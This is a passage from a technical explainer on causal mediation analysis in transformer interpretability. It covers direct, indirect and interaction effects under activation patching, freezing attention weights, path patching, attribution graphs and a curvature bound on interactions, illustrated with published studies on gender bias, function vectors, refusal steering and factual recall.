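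The names for these effects are confusing for historical reasons. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE) holds the treatment at its baseline, so it is what Robins, Greenland and VanderWeele call the pure indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use NIE only for the version that holds the treatment at a, because most researchers now use noising.

| Difference | Abbreviation | Robins and Greenland's name | Pearl's name |
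|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | PIE | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | NIE | Total indirect effect | The natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | PDE | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect |
| Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | PDE + INT | Total direct effect | The natural direct effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped |

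So two papers may both report an "NIE" for the same head, with values that differ by the whole interaction. The safest way to compare them is to check which input each paper ran the network on and which activation it inserted.

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition of 2014 splits the pure direct effect further. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its general form, which uses a fixed reference value m* for the mediator. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the effect of changing the input while the mediator stays at m* in both runs:

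CDE = Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*)

The rest of the pure direct effect, PDE − CDE, is the reference interaction. It measures how much the effect of the bypass changes when the mediator moves from m* to its ordinary counterfactual value. In a network, m* could be the component's average activation, and the CDE then measures how much of the total effect remains after mean ablation. Computing the CDE takes two more runs. Suppose that in the worked example these give 2.6 on the factual prompt and −0.2 on the counterfactual prompt. The CDE is then 2.8, and the pure direct effect of 3.2 includes a reference interaction of 0.4.

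The choice of m* is arbitrary, and a different choice divides the 3.2 differently but leaves PIE and INT unchanged. If m* is M(a'), the reference interaction is zero and the four-way decomposition reduces to the three-way one. Studies that patch from a counterfactual prompt therefore lose little by using three terms. The fourth term is useful when a researcher also wants to know what happens if the component is permanently disabled.

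### Computing what epidemiologists have to infer

In the example of the drug and the aspirin, Y(a, M(a')) would be the health of a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Epidemiologists can't observe this in a trial, because a patient who has taken the drug can't also go without it. The same problem applies to Y(a', M(a)), so they can't compute PIE, PDE or INT for an individual.

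They can estimate averages over a population if they make strong assumptions. No unmeasured factor may influence any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. The treatment must also not affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, if the drug also disturbs sleep, and bad sleep both causes headaches and slows recovery, they can't use the data to separate the route through aspirin from the others.

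Transformers violate the last assumption. The residual stream in early layers depends on the prompt and feeds both the component and the bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that every component has such a shared cause, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl named a "recanting witness" in 2005. It would be impossible to recover the separate effects from data collected by watching a network run normally.

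Patching avoids the problem because a noising run produces Y(a, M(a')) exactly for a single prompt pair, with no statistical model and no assumptions about shared causes. Each pair therefore has its own PIE, PDE and INT. Uncertainty arises only when the researcher generalises to untested prompts. However, the NIE still includes the interaction, even when it is computed exactly.

### Direct and indirect effects of gender bias

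When Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models, they found so little interaction between attention heads and the paths that bypass them that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. They were studying how models associate occupations with gender. Given "The nurse said that", a model may assign a higher probability to "she" than to "he", so they measured bias by dividing the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In one example, changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from 0.14 to 13.1.

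They expressed each effect as a proportion of the original ratio, so the total effect in this example is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. In the notation of the four runs, the edited sentence is a and the original sentence is a'. They used Pearl's names, so their natural indirect effect is the PIE and their natural direct effect is the PDE.

They tested two kinds of mediator, neurons and attention weights. For the occupation sentences, the mediators were single neurons, meaning the individual numbers in the vector that a layer passes on for the occupation word. They filled 17 templates with 169 occupations to get 2,873 sentences. For attention, they used longer sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" (suggesting the nurse) or "was screaming" (suggesting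 the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights from that final word. They replaced only the weights, so the value vectors that the weights multiply came from whichever sentence the model was processing.

The indirect effects were concentrated in a few parts of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching ten attention heads on Winobias had as much effect as patching all 144. When Vig and colleagues patched all the heads together, the effect differed from the sum of the single-head effects by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the heads than bypassed them.

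The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, both for each of the ten strongest heads and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues called this surprising, since the effects don't have to add up in a nonlinear model. They found a similar pattern in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Results for models that fill in masked words were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several tokens.

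For single heads, near-additivity is only weak evidence that the interaction is unimportant. Most heads have a small indirect effect, so PDE is close to TE whatever the interaction is. For example, if TE is 0.25, PIE is 0.02 and INT is −0.01, then PIE and PDE add up to 0.26, which is close to TE, but the interaction makes the head's noising effect half its denoising effect. To see whether the interaction matters for a head, a researcher has to compare INT with PIE, or equivalently NIE with PIE.

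Vig and colleagues also made this more demanding comparison, plotting the two versions of the indirect effect against each other for all heads and all Winobias examples. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two versions were about equal on average. The fit explained 78% of the variance, so there could still be sizeable interactions in particular heads on particular sentences.

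Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the small interactions to the prompts, which differ by only a pronoun. When they ranked GPT-2 small's heads on the gender-bias task by NIE and again by PIE, the rank correlation was 0.603, considerably lower than the near-equality in the earlier study might suggest. The two results can both be right, because a rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many with almost no effect, and small interactions can easily reorder those. So Vig's result supports ignoring the interaction when adding up the effects of attention on this task, but it doesn't justify treating noising and denoising as interchangeable for ranking heads.

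### Who gets the interaction

A researcher who wants one number for the component and one for the bypass has to decide what to do with INT. The four runs can't settle this, because every option uses the same four outputs. For the worked example, the options are:

| Treatment of the interaction | Component | Bypass | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the component | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| All to the bypass | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
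| Reported separately | 1.5 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Half to each | 1.15 | 2.85 | 0 |

Robins and Greenland proposed both options that assign the whole interaction to one side, either the component or the bypass. Researchers who noise a component assign the interaction to the component, usually without saying so. Researchers who denoise a component and credit the rest of the total effect to the remainder of the network assign the interaction to the bypass.

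The interaction would vanish if the input did not change the component, and also if it did not change the bypass, so the same argument can be made for crediting either one with the interaction. In medicine there may be practical reasons to treat the two differently, for instance if doctors can control the aspirin but not the drug's other effects. Inside a network there is no such reason to treat the component and the bypass differently, so the argument does not favor either.

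Splitting the interaction equally gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It considers every order in which the factors could change and averages each factor's contribution over those orders. With two factors there are only two orders. If the component changes first, it contributes PIE, and if it changes after the bypass, it contributes NIE. Its share is the average of the two:

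Component's share = (PIE + NIE)/2 = PIE + INT/2

Bypass's share = PDE + INT/2

The shares always add up to the total effect, and they don't depend on the order in which the researcher patches the factors. These properties are useful for ranking components, but the average hides how the factors interact. A's share is 0.5 in the AND circuit, where its PIE is 0 and its NIE is 1, and also in the OR circuit, where its PIE is 1 and its NIE is 0. A component that contributes half the effect with no interaction would also receive 0.5.

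The choice should depend on the question. NIE measures the effect of removing a head from a working model, while PIE shows whether the head's signal can produce the behaviour when nothing else supports it. For understanding a mechanism, it seems best to report PIE, PDE and INT separately, since a reader can compute the other options from them but can't recover them from a single share.

### The scale of the output

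Whether an interaction exists at all can depend on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference and its bypass adds 4, regardless of each other, starting from −4 on the counterfactual prompt. The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so converting it to odds or to a probability is simple (the probability here counts only the two candidate answers):

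| Measure | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.28 |
| Odds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 7.39 | +6.27 |

Denoising the component raises the probability by 10 percentage points, while noising it lowers the probability by 38, so the component would seem to depend on the bypass. This apparent interaction comes entirely from the curve that converts logits to probabilities, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points depending on the starting value.

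The sign of INT can change as well. If the counterfactual logit difference is 0, and the component and the bypass each add 2, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. INT is −0.28, which suggests duplication, even though the effects still add exactly in logits.

Accuracy is worse because it has a sharp threshold, so a component that behaves identically can appear to be part of an AND circuit or an OR circuit, depending on the starting logit difference. Suppose the model is correct whenever the logit difference is above zero, and the component and the bypass each add 2. Starting from −3, both are needed to make the answer correct, so accuracy shows an AND circuit with an INT of +1. Starting from −1, either is enough, so accuracy shows an OR circuit with an INT of −1.

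Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploratory work because each component's addition to the residual stream changes it by a roughly fixed amount, whatever its starting value. An interaction measured in logits therefore comes from operations inside the network, such as attention and normalisation, rather than from the final conversion to probabilities. Someone who cares how often a model gives a harmful answer still needs probabilities. An interaction on that scale is a real feature of the model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that two parts of the network influence each other.

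Ratios need particular care, because effects that add in logits multiply in odds. Applying the exponential function to the decomposition turns it into a product:

Total odds ratio = e^PIE × e^PDE × e^INT

In the worked example, where the total effect is 4.0 logits, this gives 54.6 = 4.48 × 24.5 × 0.50. The component alone multiplies the odds by 4.48, the bypass alone multiplies them by 24.5, and the interaction halves the product. An interaction factor of 1 would mean no interaction.

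Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio but added up proportional changes in it. This makes little difference when effects are small. For example, two independent increases of 10% compound to 21%, close to their sum of 20%. The average total effect on Winobias in GPT-2 small was only 0.25, so their near-additive result for attention would be much the same if measured in logits.

The effects were far larger for neurons, and the choice of scale affects the conclusion. In GPT-2 small, the proportional effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons combine synergistically. But if each neuron multiplied the ratio by a fixed factor, regardless of the others, single effects that sum to 4.0 could produce a joint effect of up to e⁴ − 1, or about 54, on a single sentence. So up to about half of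 the apparent synergy might come from adding quantities that should be multiplied. In GPT-2 large, the single effects added up to 2.1, which by the same reasoning allows a joint effect of up to about 7, far below the measured 96.9.

These limits are rough because they apply to one sentence at a time, while the published figures average over sentences with very different effects. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female occupations and 15 for stereotypically male ones, and a few sentences with huge ratios can dominate such an average. Vig and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with three other measures and found broadly the same pattern of total and indirect effects, but none was the logarithm of the ratio. Taking logarithms before averaging would show how much of the neurons' synergy remains.

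## Holding coefficients fixed in some layers while others vary

Patching an attention head's output replaces its attention weights and value vectors together. The output is a sum of weights times values, so it can change because the head attends to a different token or because the token it attends to carries different information. Vig and colleagues separated these effects by patching only the attention weights. More recent experiments do this systematically, and their results differ on whether the weights or the values matter more.

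### Freezing a coefficient

To freeze a coefficient, the researcher saves its value in one run and uses it in a second. With attention weights, the second run still computes queries, keys and values, but the researcher overwrites the weights in the chosen layers before the heads use them. Everything else, including the attention weights in the other layers, responds to the second input.

Holding coefficients fixed in some layers while others vary is activation patching applied to a coefficient, so the four-run decomposition still holds, where M is now the weights. The weights' NIE is the drop in the output when the factual input runs with counterfactual weights, and it includes their interaction with the rest of the network.

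The choice of layers determines which hypothesis the experiment tests. If a researcher suspects that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect the answer only by changing where the name movers attend, they can noise the S-inhibition heads while freezing the name movers' attention weights at their factual values. If they are right, the noise should have almost no effect on the answer. Freezing the attention weights in all later layers would be a less specific test, because it would also block any other head whose attention responds to the same signal. Freezing them in earlier layers would change nothing, because those layers run before the noise is added.

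### One attention weight times one value

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a token in the factual run and 0.2 in the counterfactual run. At full weight, the token's value would add 2 to the logit difference in the factual run and 1 in the counterfactual run. The four combinations are:

| | Counterfactual value (1) | Factual value (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual weight (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
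| Factual weight (0.8) | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The total change is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Changing only the weight gives 0.6, and changing only the value gives 0.2. The remaining 0.6 is the interaction. With w for the weight and v for the value, the general rule is:

wv − w'v' = (w − w')v' + w'(v − v') + (w − w')(v − v')

The last term is the product of the two changes, so it disappears only if the weight or the value stays the same.

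In the same example, freezing the weight at 0.2 while everything else becomes factual loses 1.2 of the total effect of 1.4, or 86%. Freezing the value at 1 instead loses 0.8, or 57%. These losses add up to 143% because each includes the whole interaction, so they are not shares of the total effect. Measuring the interaction requires all four combinations of weight and value.

A real head attends to many tokens, and its output is the sum of each token's attention weight times its value. Because the weights sum to one, moving attention between tokens changes the output only if their values differ. If "Mary" and "John" both had a value of 2, shifting the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8 would leave the output at 2. With values of 2 and −2, the same shift would move the output from 1.2 to −1.2. The interaction is then a sum over tokens, which is positive if attention moves towards tokens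 whose values rise and negative if it moves towards tokens whose values fall.

### Attention and values in function vectors

If a prompt lists a few countries with their capitals, a model will often give the capital of the next country. Certain attention heads encode this rule in their outputs at the final token, and researchers call the sum of those outputs a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream on a prompt without examples can make the model follow the same rule.

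In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the examples in a prompt improve this vector by influencing one another. In a normal run, later examples attend to earlier ones, which they call contextualisation. For comparison, they blocked all attention between examples, and between the examples and the new item, but let the final token attend to everything. Each example then produced the same keys and values as it would have alone.

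The researchers combined the two runs in a 2×2 design. They took the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, from either the contextualised or the uncontextualised run, and chose the source of the values independently. They made these replacements in every attention head, but only for attention from the final token. Each combination gave a function vector, which they scored by the accuracy it produced on prompts without examples.

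The study covered three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Five tasks were ordinary and five were ambiguous. In the ambiguous tasks, about two thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule. For example, "put" followed by "put" fits both "form the past tense" and "copy the word". Each prompt contained 3, 5 or 10 examples, and the ambiguous examples came in two arrangements, which gave 90 ordinary and 180 ambiguous settings across the six models.

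For each setting, the researchers used the Shapley method to split the accuracy gain from contextualisation between attention and values, and counted a factor as active if its share was at least 5 percentage points.

| | Ordinary tasks (90 settings) | Ambiguous tasks (180 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 25 | 93 |
| Values only | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |

On ambiguous tasks, attention was active in 146 settings and values in only 56. This may be because contextualisation shifts attention towards the unambiguous examples. In one ambiguous task with ten examples, it raised their share of attention from 32% to 61%. Attention favoured these examples somewhat even without contextualisation, and this preference depended on their keys. It disappeared when Entang Wang and colleagues gave the ambiguous examples keys taken from unambiguous ones.

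The values had a less consistent role. Switching the values while holding attention in its contextualised state changed the direction of the function vector only moderately (cosine similarity between about 0.75 and 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). The switch helped or harmed accuracy depending on the task and model.

These counts do not measure how much attention and values interact. The paper states that the two shares sum to the whole gain "when effects are additive", but Shapley shares always do, because they split any interaction equally. A setting would therefore count as "both" even if neither factor helped alone, provided the two together raised accuracy by at least 10 points. Some of the 53 ambiguous settings in that row could be of this kind. Computing the interaction from the four accuracies would show how much the factors interact in their effect on accuracy, but part of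 that interaction could come from the threshold in accuracy or from the researchers' choice of the best layer and strength separately for each function vector.

### Attention and values in refusal steering

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found nearly the opposite pattern for a steering vector that controls refusal. The vector is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it at every token makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

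To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model without steering before generating each new token and saved the weights from every layer. They then ran it with steering on the same text, substituted the saved weights and took the most probable next token. They froze the values in the same way. Two further interventions removed only the steering vector, first from the input to the heads' values and then from the input to the MLP layers, and left in place the other changes that steering had caused earlier in the network.

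The table gives the loss of steering performance in percentage points, as a range over the three models and as an average over all six combinations of model and dataset. (The paper writes these losses as percentages, but they are differences between rates.)

| Intervention | Loss on harmless prompts | Loss on harmful prompts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights | 3 to 11 | 6 to 15 | 8.83 |
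| Freeze values | 47 to 96 | 50 to 74 | 64.00 |
| Remove the vector from the value inputs | 17 to 86 | 38 to 60 | 47.00 |
| Remove the vector from the MLP inputs | 29 to 60 | 23 to 76 | 45.17 |

A separate analysis supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues ranked the connections through which the steering effect spreads, and almost none of the strongest led to queries or keys.

Part of the result follows from how attention averages values. The researchers add the same vector at every token, so apart from normalisation, every value shifts by the same amount, and so does their weighted average, whatever the weights are. Cheng and colleagues derive a version that includes normalisation, in which the steering vector's direct contribution in each head has the same direction for every input and varies only in size. In the function-vector study, the tokens carried different information,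 some of it ambiguous, so where the heads attended mattered much more. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general claim that attention or values matter more.

Freezing the attention weights blocks the steering vector's immediate effect on attention but not its effect through earlier output. The saved weights come from an unsteered run on text that the steered model has already written. If the response begins with a refusal, the saved weights will reflect those words.

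Cheng and colleagues did not freeze the weights and the values together, so their results don't give the interaction between them. The losses from freezing the values and from removing the vector from the MLP inputs add up to 109 points, which is more than the largest possible loss, so these losses overlap too. They also measured only the rate of refusal or compliance, which misses changes too small to alter the response. The experiments cover one behaviour and one steering layer per model, and other steering vectors may depend more on attention.

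### Attention and values in counting symbols

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen used artificial prompts to control the input more tightly. Each prompt contains 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a fixed cue. They measured how strongly Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, prefers "various" to "successful" as the next token. Neither answer is correct. They studied the count effect, which is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

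They first searched for small sets of heads that carry the count effect, separately for four orderings of the letters. For representative heads from each set, they then patched either the attention pattern or the written values at the final token, using activations from the other count. They scored each patch by how closely it reproduced the count effect:

score = 1 − |count effect − effect of the patch| / |count effect|

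| Order of the letters | Heads patched | Attention only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Values account for most of the effect in three of the orderings. When all the Cs come first, attention accounts for slightly more than values. Changing only the order can therefore shift the balance between attention and values, even with the same model, letters and answer words.

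Li and colleagues warn that the two scores are not an additive decomposition. We can say a little more about the first ordering because it involves a single head, L10H2, and patching that head's whole output scored 0.974. Overshooting lowers the score as much as undershooting, so a patch that scores 0.35 reproduces at least 35% of the count effect. The separate effects of the two partial patches must therefore sum to at least 123% of the count effect, while patching the whole output reproduces at most about 103%. If all three scores come from the same procedure, the interaction is negative and at least a fifth as large as the count effect. The count effect is only 0.239 logits in this ordering, so the interaction may be only about 0.05 logits.

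### Direct and total effects of a head

Researchers can also freeze whole components to find out whether a head affects the output directly or through later components. Ordinary patching measures the head's total effect, including the response of every later component. To measure only the head's direct effect on the logits, researchers patch the head and freeze all later heads and MLP layers at the outputs they had before the patch.

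For example, suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 2.0, but by only 0.5 when the later components are frozen. The 0.5 is the head's direct effect, and the other 1.5 depends on later components responding to the head. A name mover should have a large direct effect because it writes the answer itself, whereas an S-inhibition head should act mostly through other heads. The total and direct effects can also differ because later heads compensate for the patch, which freezing prevents.

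For a head's direct effect on the logits, the patched head is the cause and the later components are the mediators. This effect differs from the pure direct effect, which bypasses the patched component.

### Path patching

The IOI study introduced path patching to find which later component receives a head's signal. The researcher chooses a sender, such as an S-inhibition head, and a receiver, such as the query input of a name mover. The researcher first runs the factual prompt with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and all other heads frozen at their factual outputs, and saves the receiver's resulting input. The researcher then runs the factual prompt again, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved version and recomputing everything after it. If the answer changes, the sender affects it through that receiver.

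Researchers usually start at the output and work backwards, finding the heads that affect the logits and then the heads that affect those heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used this technique to compare models trained in different languages, treats it as the most widely accepted method in the field, but one that by itself only identifies important heads. Researchers need other evidence, such as attention patterns, to work out what those heads do.

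*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Its simplest example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input, so the final output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each path through the network. By giving each appearance its own copy of x, a researcher can use the counterfactual input on one path and keep the factual input on the other three.

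For example, suppose f₀ squares its input, and f₁ subtracts 4 from its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. The factual input is 2 and the counterfactual input is 1.

| Paths given the counterfactual input | Output | Fall from the factual output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Straight to the output | 7 | 1 |
| Through f₀ only | 5 | 3 |
| Through f₁ only | 7 | 1 |
| Through f₀ and then f₁ | 6 | 2 |
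| Both paths that enter f₁ | 6 | 2 |
| All four | 2 | 6 |

Tracing paths shows where effects interact but does not remove the interaction. Here, the four separate effects add up to 7, but the total effect is 6. The difference comes from the two paths that meet in f₁. Separately, they lower the output by 1 and 2, but together they lower it by only 2, because f₁ cannot fall below zero.

A path-specific effect is the effect of changing the input along chosen paths only. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that path patching computes a deterministic version of Pearl's definition of this effect. The table also gives an example of the recanting witness problem, since measuring the path "through f₀ and then f₁" requires f₀ to pass 1 to f₁ while passing 4 to the output. An intermediate variable in a patient cannot be high for one of its consequences and low for another, but a researcher working with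 a network can compute f₀ twice and send each result along a different path.

The drawback of copying is that the number of paths doubles with every layer that has a bypass. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths before we divide the layers into heads or count tokens separately. Researchers therefore test hypotheses about groups of paths.

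### Testing an account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads this way in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In this account, an induction head uses the current token as its query, a previous-token head supplies the keys, and the values come straight from the embedding of the attended token. The researchers treated these routes as important and gave counterfactual text to all other routes into the model's two induction heads. They measured how much this changed the loss (the model's error in predicting the next token). On their scale, 100% means the loss did not change on any token, and 0% means the account is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do not matter.

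The claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7% and the claim about keys 53.3%. All three together scored only 28.2%. The researchers then added routes in three steps:

| Change to the account | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Let first-layer heads pass on information about the same token, as well as its embedding | 48.6% |
| Let keys and queries depend on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
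| Let one of the heads favour tokens that tend to recur, whatever preceded them | 73.5% |

The standard account was therefore mostly incomplete rather than mistaken. The first scores don't show whether the claims interact. Tested separately, the claims leave 36%, 51% and 47% unexplained, a sum of 134%, while together they leave 72%. An interaction could explain the difference, but so could cancellation, because the measure averages absolute changes in loss. If testing one claim raises the loss on a token and testing another lowers it, the changes partly cancel when the researchers test both together, even if the effects add exactly.

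A hypothesis can also score highly without including every path that matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote of identical components. A hypothesis that includes any majority of them would score perfectly, even though the omitted components do the same thing. They applied the method only to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Severing the MLP layers in factual recall

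In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) froze components to find out how restoring an activation makes the right answer more likely again. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

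The restored stream feeds the MLP layers above it, so its effect might depend on them. To test this, the researchers restored the stream again but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, which they called severing the MLP layers. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. Severing the attention layers did not produce this pattern. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the same pair of tests as part of a later method for editing many facts at once.

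The result is good evidence that the early layers' contribution depends on the middle MLP layers. It does not show that those MLP layers can produce the answer by themselves, because the loss from severing is an NIE and so includes any interaction between the MLP outputs and the restored stream. Separating that interaction from the MLP layers' own effect would require the reverse run, with the MLP outputs taken from the restored run and the stream left noisy. Meng and colleagues also measured probabilities, so some of the apparent dependence could come from the probability scale. The noise may also have exaggerated the role of the middle layers.

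### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are built by freezing coefficients throughout the network. The method replaces the MLP layers with learned features that are easier to interpret, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt under study. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and an error term for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. A researcher can draw the computation as a graph with a single number on each connection, and trace an answer back through several steps without a new run for every pair of components.

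Freezing the coefficients leaves out of the graph every effect that works by changing them. In the earlier example, the weight stays at its factual value of 0.8, so changing the value from 1 to 2 contributes 0.8, which is the value's separate effect of 0.2 plus the whole interaction of 0.6. The weight's own effect of 0.6 is missing. The graph would show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. This omits most of the mechanism for induction heads and for the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit.

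Freezing normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose two components add 6 and 2 to the logit difference before normalisation, which divides both by 4, so they contribute 1.5 and 0.5. If removing the larger one reduced the divisor to 2, the smaller one would contribute 1. In a graph with a fixed divisor, it still contributes 0.5, so the graph wrongly predicts the effect of the removal. Researchers therefore check the graphs by intervening on features in the original model.

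Later in 2025, a team at Anthropic extended the method to the attention weights. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights. The team divided each score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Each contribution depends on both features, so this restores some of the missing interactions to the analysis.

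### Scaling a coefficient

A researcher can also multiply a coefficient by a chosen factor instead of replacing it with a value from another run. A factor of 1 leaves the coefficient unchanged, and a factor of 0 removes the vector that the coefficient multiplies. Intermediate and larger factors show how the output changes with the coefficient's size. This method needs no counterfactual prompt, but the resulting activation may not occur on any real input. For instance, if the researcher scales one attention weight without adjusting the others, the weights no longer sum to one.

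Two 2024 studies established the approach for language models. In one, Francesco Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that Google developed the iPhone, and asked them to complete the same sentence. GPT-2 usually repeated the false answer. A few attention heads in late layers attended to that answer and lowered its score. When the researchers multiplied those heads' attention to it by five, GPT-2 gave the true answer on about half of the prompts, up from a few per cent. The experiment showed how much a few attention weights could influence the answer, but only at the existing value vectors, which it left unchanged.

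In the same year, Niklas Stoehr and colleagues proposed activation scaling, which learns the factors by training. The training objective favours factors that swap the scores of the right and wrong answers, leave other behaviour unchanged and differ from 1 in as few places as possible. Each scaled component has only one factor, so the result is much easier to inspect than a steering vector with thousands of entries. But the factors are trained together, so each depends on the others and does not measure its component's separate effect.

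Later work has also used scaling to analyse steering. Cheng and colleagues raised the steering strength from zero in ten equal steps and averaged the gradient of the output over them. This estimates each connection's importance over the whole range, including where the output responds nonlinearly to steering strength. They then used the average gradients to decide which entries of the steering vector to keep and which to multiply by zero. Most of the steering effect remained after they removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama, a vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left lost about 5% of its performance on held-out harmful prompts.

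## What determines the size of an interaction

How strongly a component interacts with its bypass depends on how much the component's output and the bypass each change between the two prompts, and on how curved the later computation is between them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved an exact formula that multiplies these three quantities. It shows which prompt pairs should produce almost no interaction, and it helps explain why fast gradient-based estimates miss interactions.

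### The formula and its bound

A component adds its output to the bypass, so the later layers receive only the sum. Let z' be this sum in the counterfactual run. Let δM be the change in the component's output from the counterfactual prompt to the factual one, and δB the same change in the bypass. The later layers then receive one of four values:

| Run | Value passed to the later layers |
|---|---|
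| Counterfactual | z' |
| Denoised | z' + δM |
| Noised | z' + δB |
| Factual | z' + δM + δB |

These values are the corners of a parallelogram. PIE is the change in the output along one side, from z' to z' + δM. NIE is the change along the opposite side, where the bypass has already moved by δB. They can differ only if moving the bypass changes how the output responds to the component. The second derivative measures this kind of change in slope, which leads to the formula:

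INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

H̄ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The Hessian describes how the slope of the output in each direction changes as the residual stream moves in every other direction. Multiplying H̄ by δM and δB selects the curvature involving those two directions. Because of the averaging, the formula is exact for large changes as well as small ones.

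For example, suppose the stream is a single number and the output is its square. The counterfactual value of the stream is 1, the component adds 2 and the bypass adds 3. The output is 1 with neither change, 9 with only the component's change, 16 with only the bypass's change and 36 with both. PIE is therefore 9 − 1 = 8, NIE is 36 − 16 = 20 and INT is 20 − 8 = 12. Multiplying the second derivative of the square, which is always 2, by the two changes also gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Halving both changes would reduce INT to a quarter of its size, which is 3.

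The formula also implies that the size of INT is at most the length of δM, times the length of δB, times the greatest curvature in any direction anywhere in the parallelogram. The actual size can be much smaller than this bound, because the greatest curvature may lie in a direction that neither change follows, and because positive and negative curvature may cancel in the average. Researchers can measure INT from the four runs without calculating the Hessian.

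A small interaction may still be large compared with the component's own effect. When δM is small, PIE and INT are both roughly proportional to it, so their ratio stays about the same as δM shrinks. The ratio depends on how far the bypass moves and how curved the later computation is.

### When the interaction is zero

INT is zero if the prompt pair leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two are additive throughout the parallelogram. This happens, for example, when the later computation is affine there, meaning that the output changes at a constant rate along each direction.

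The later computation can also be nonlinear without producing an interaction. Suppose the component affects only one neuron, the change in the bypass affects only another, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. INT is then zero, however nonlinearly each neuron responds to its own input. An interaction requires a later operation that combines the two changes nonlinearly. In an ordinary transformer, layer normalisation usually does this to some extent.

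These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since curvature of opposite signs can also average to zero. They also hold for functions with sharp corners, where the second derivative doesn't exist. The curvature formula requires a smooth function, but the usual operations in GPT-2 and more recent language models are smooth.

### How similarly noising and denoising rank heads

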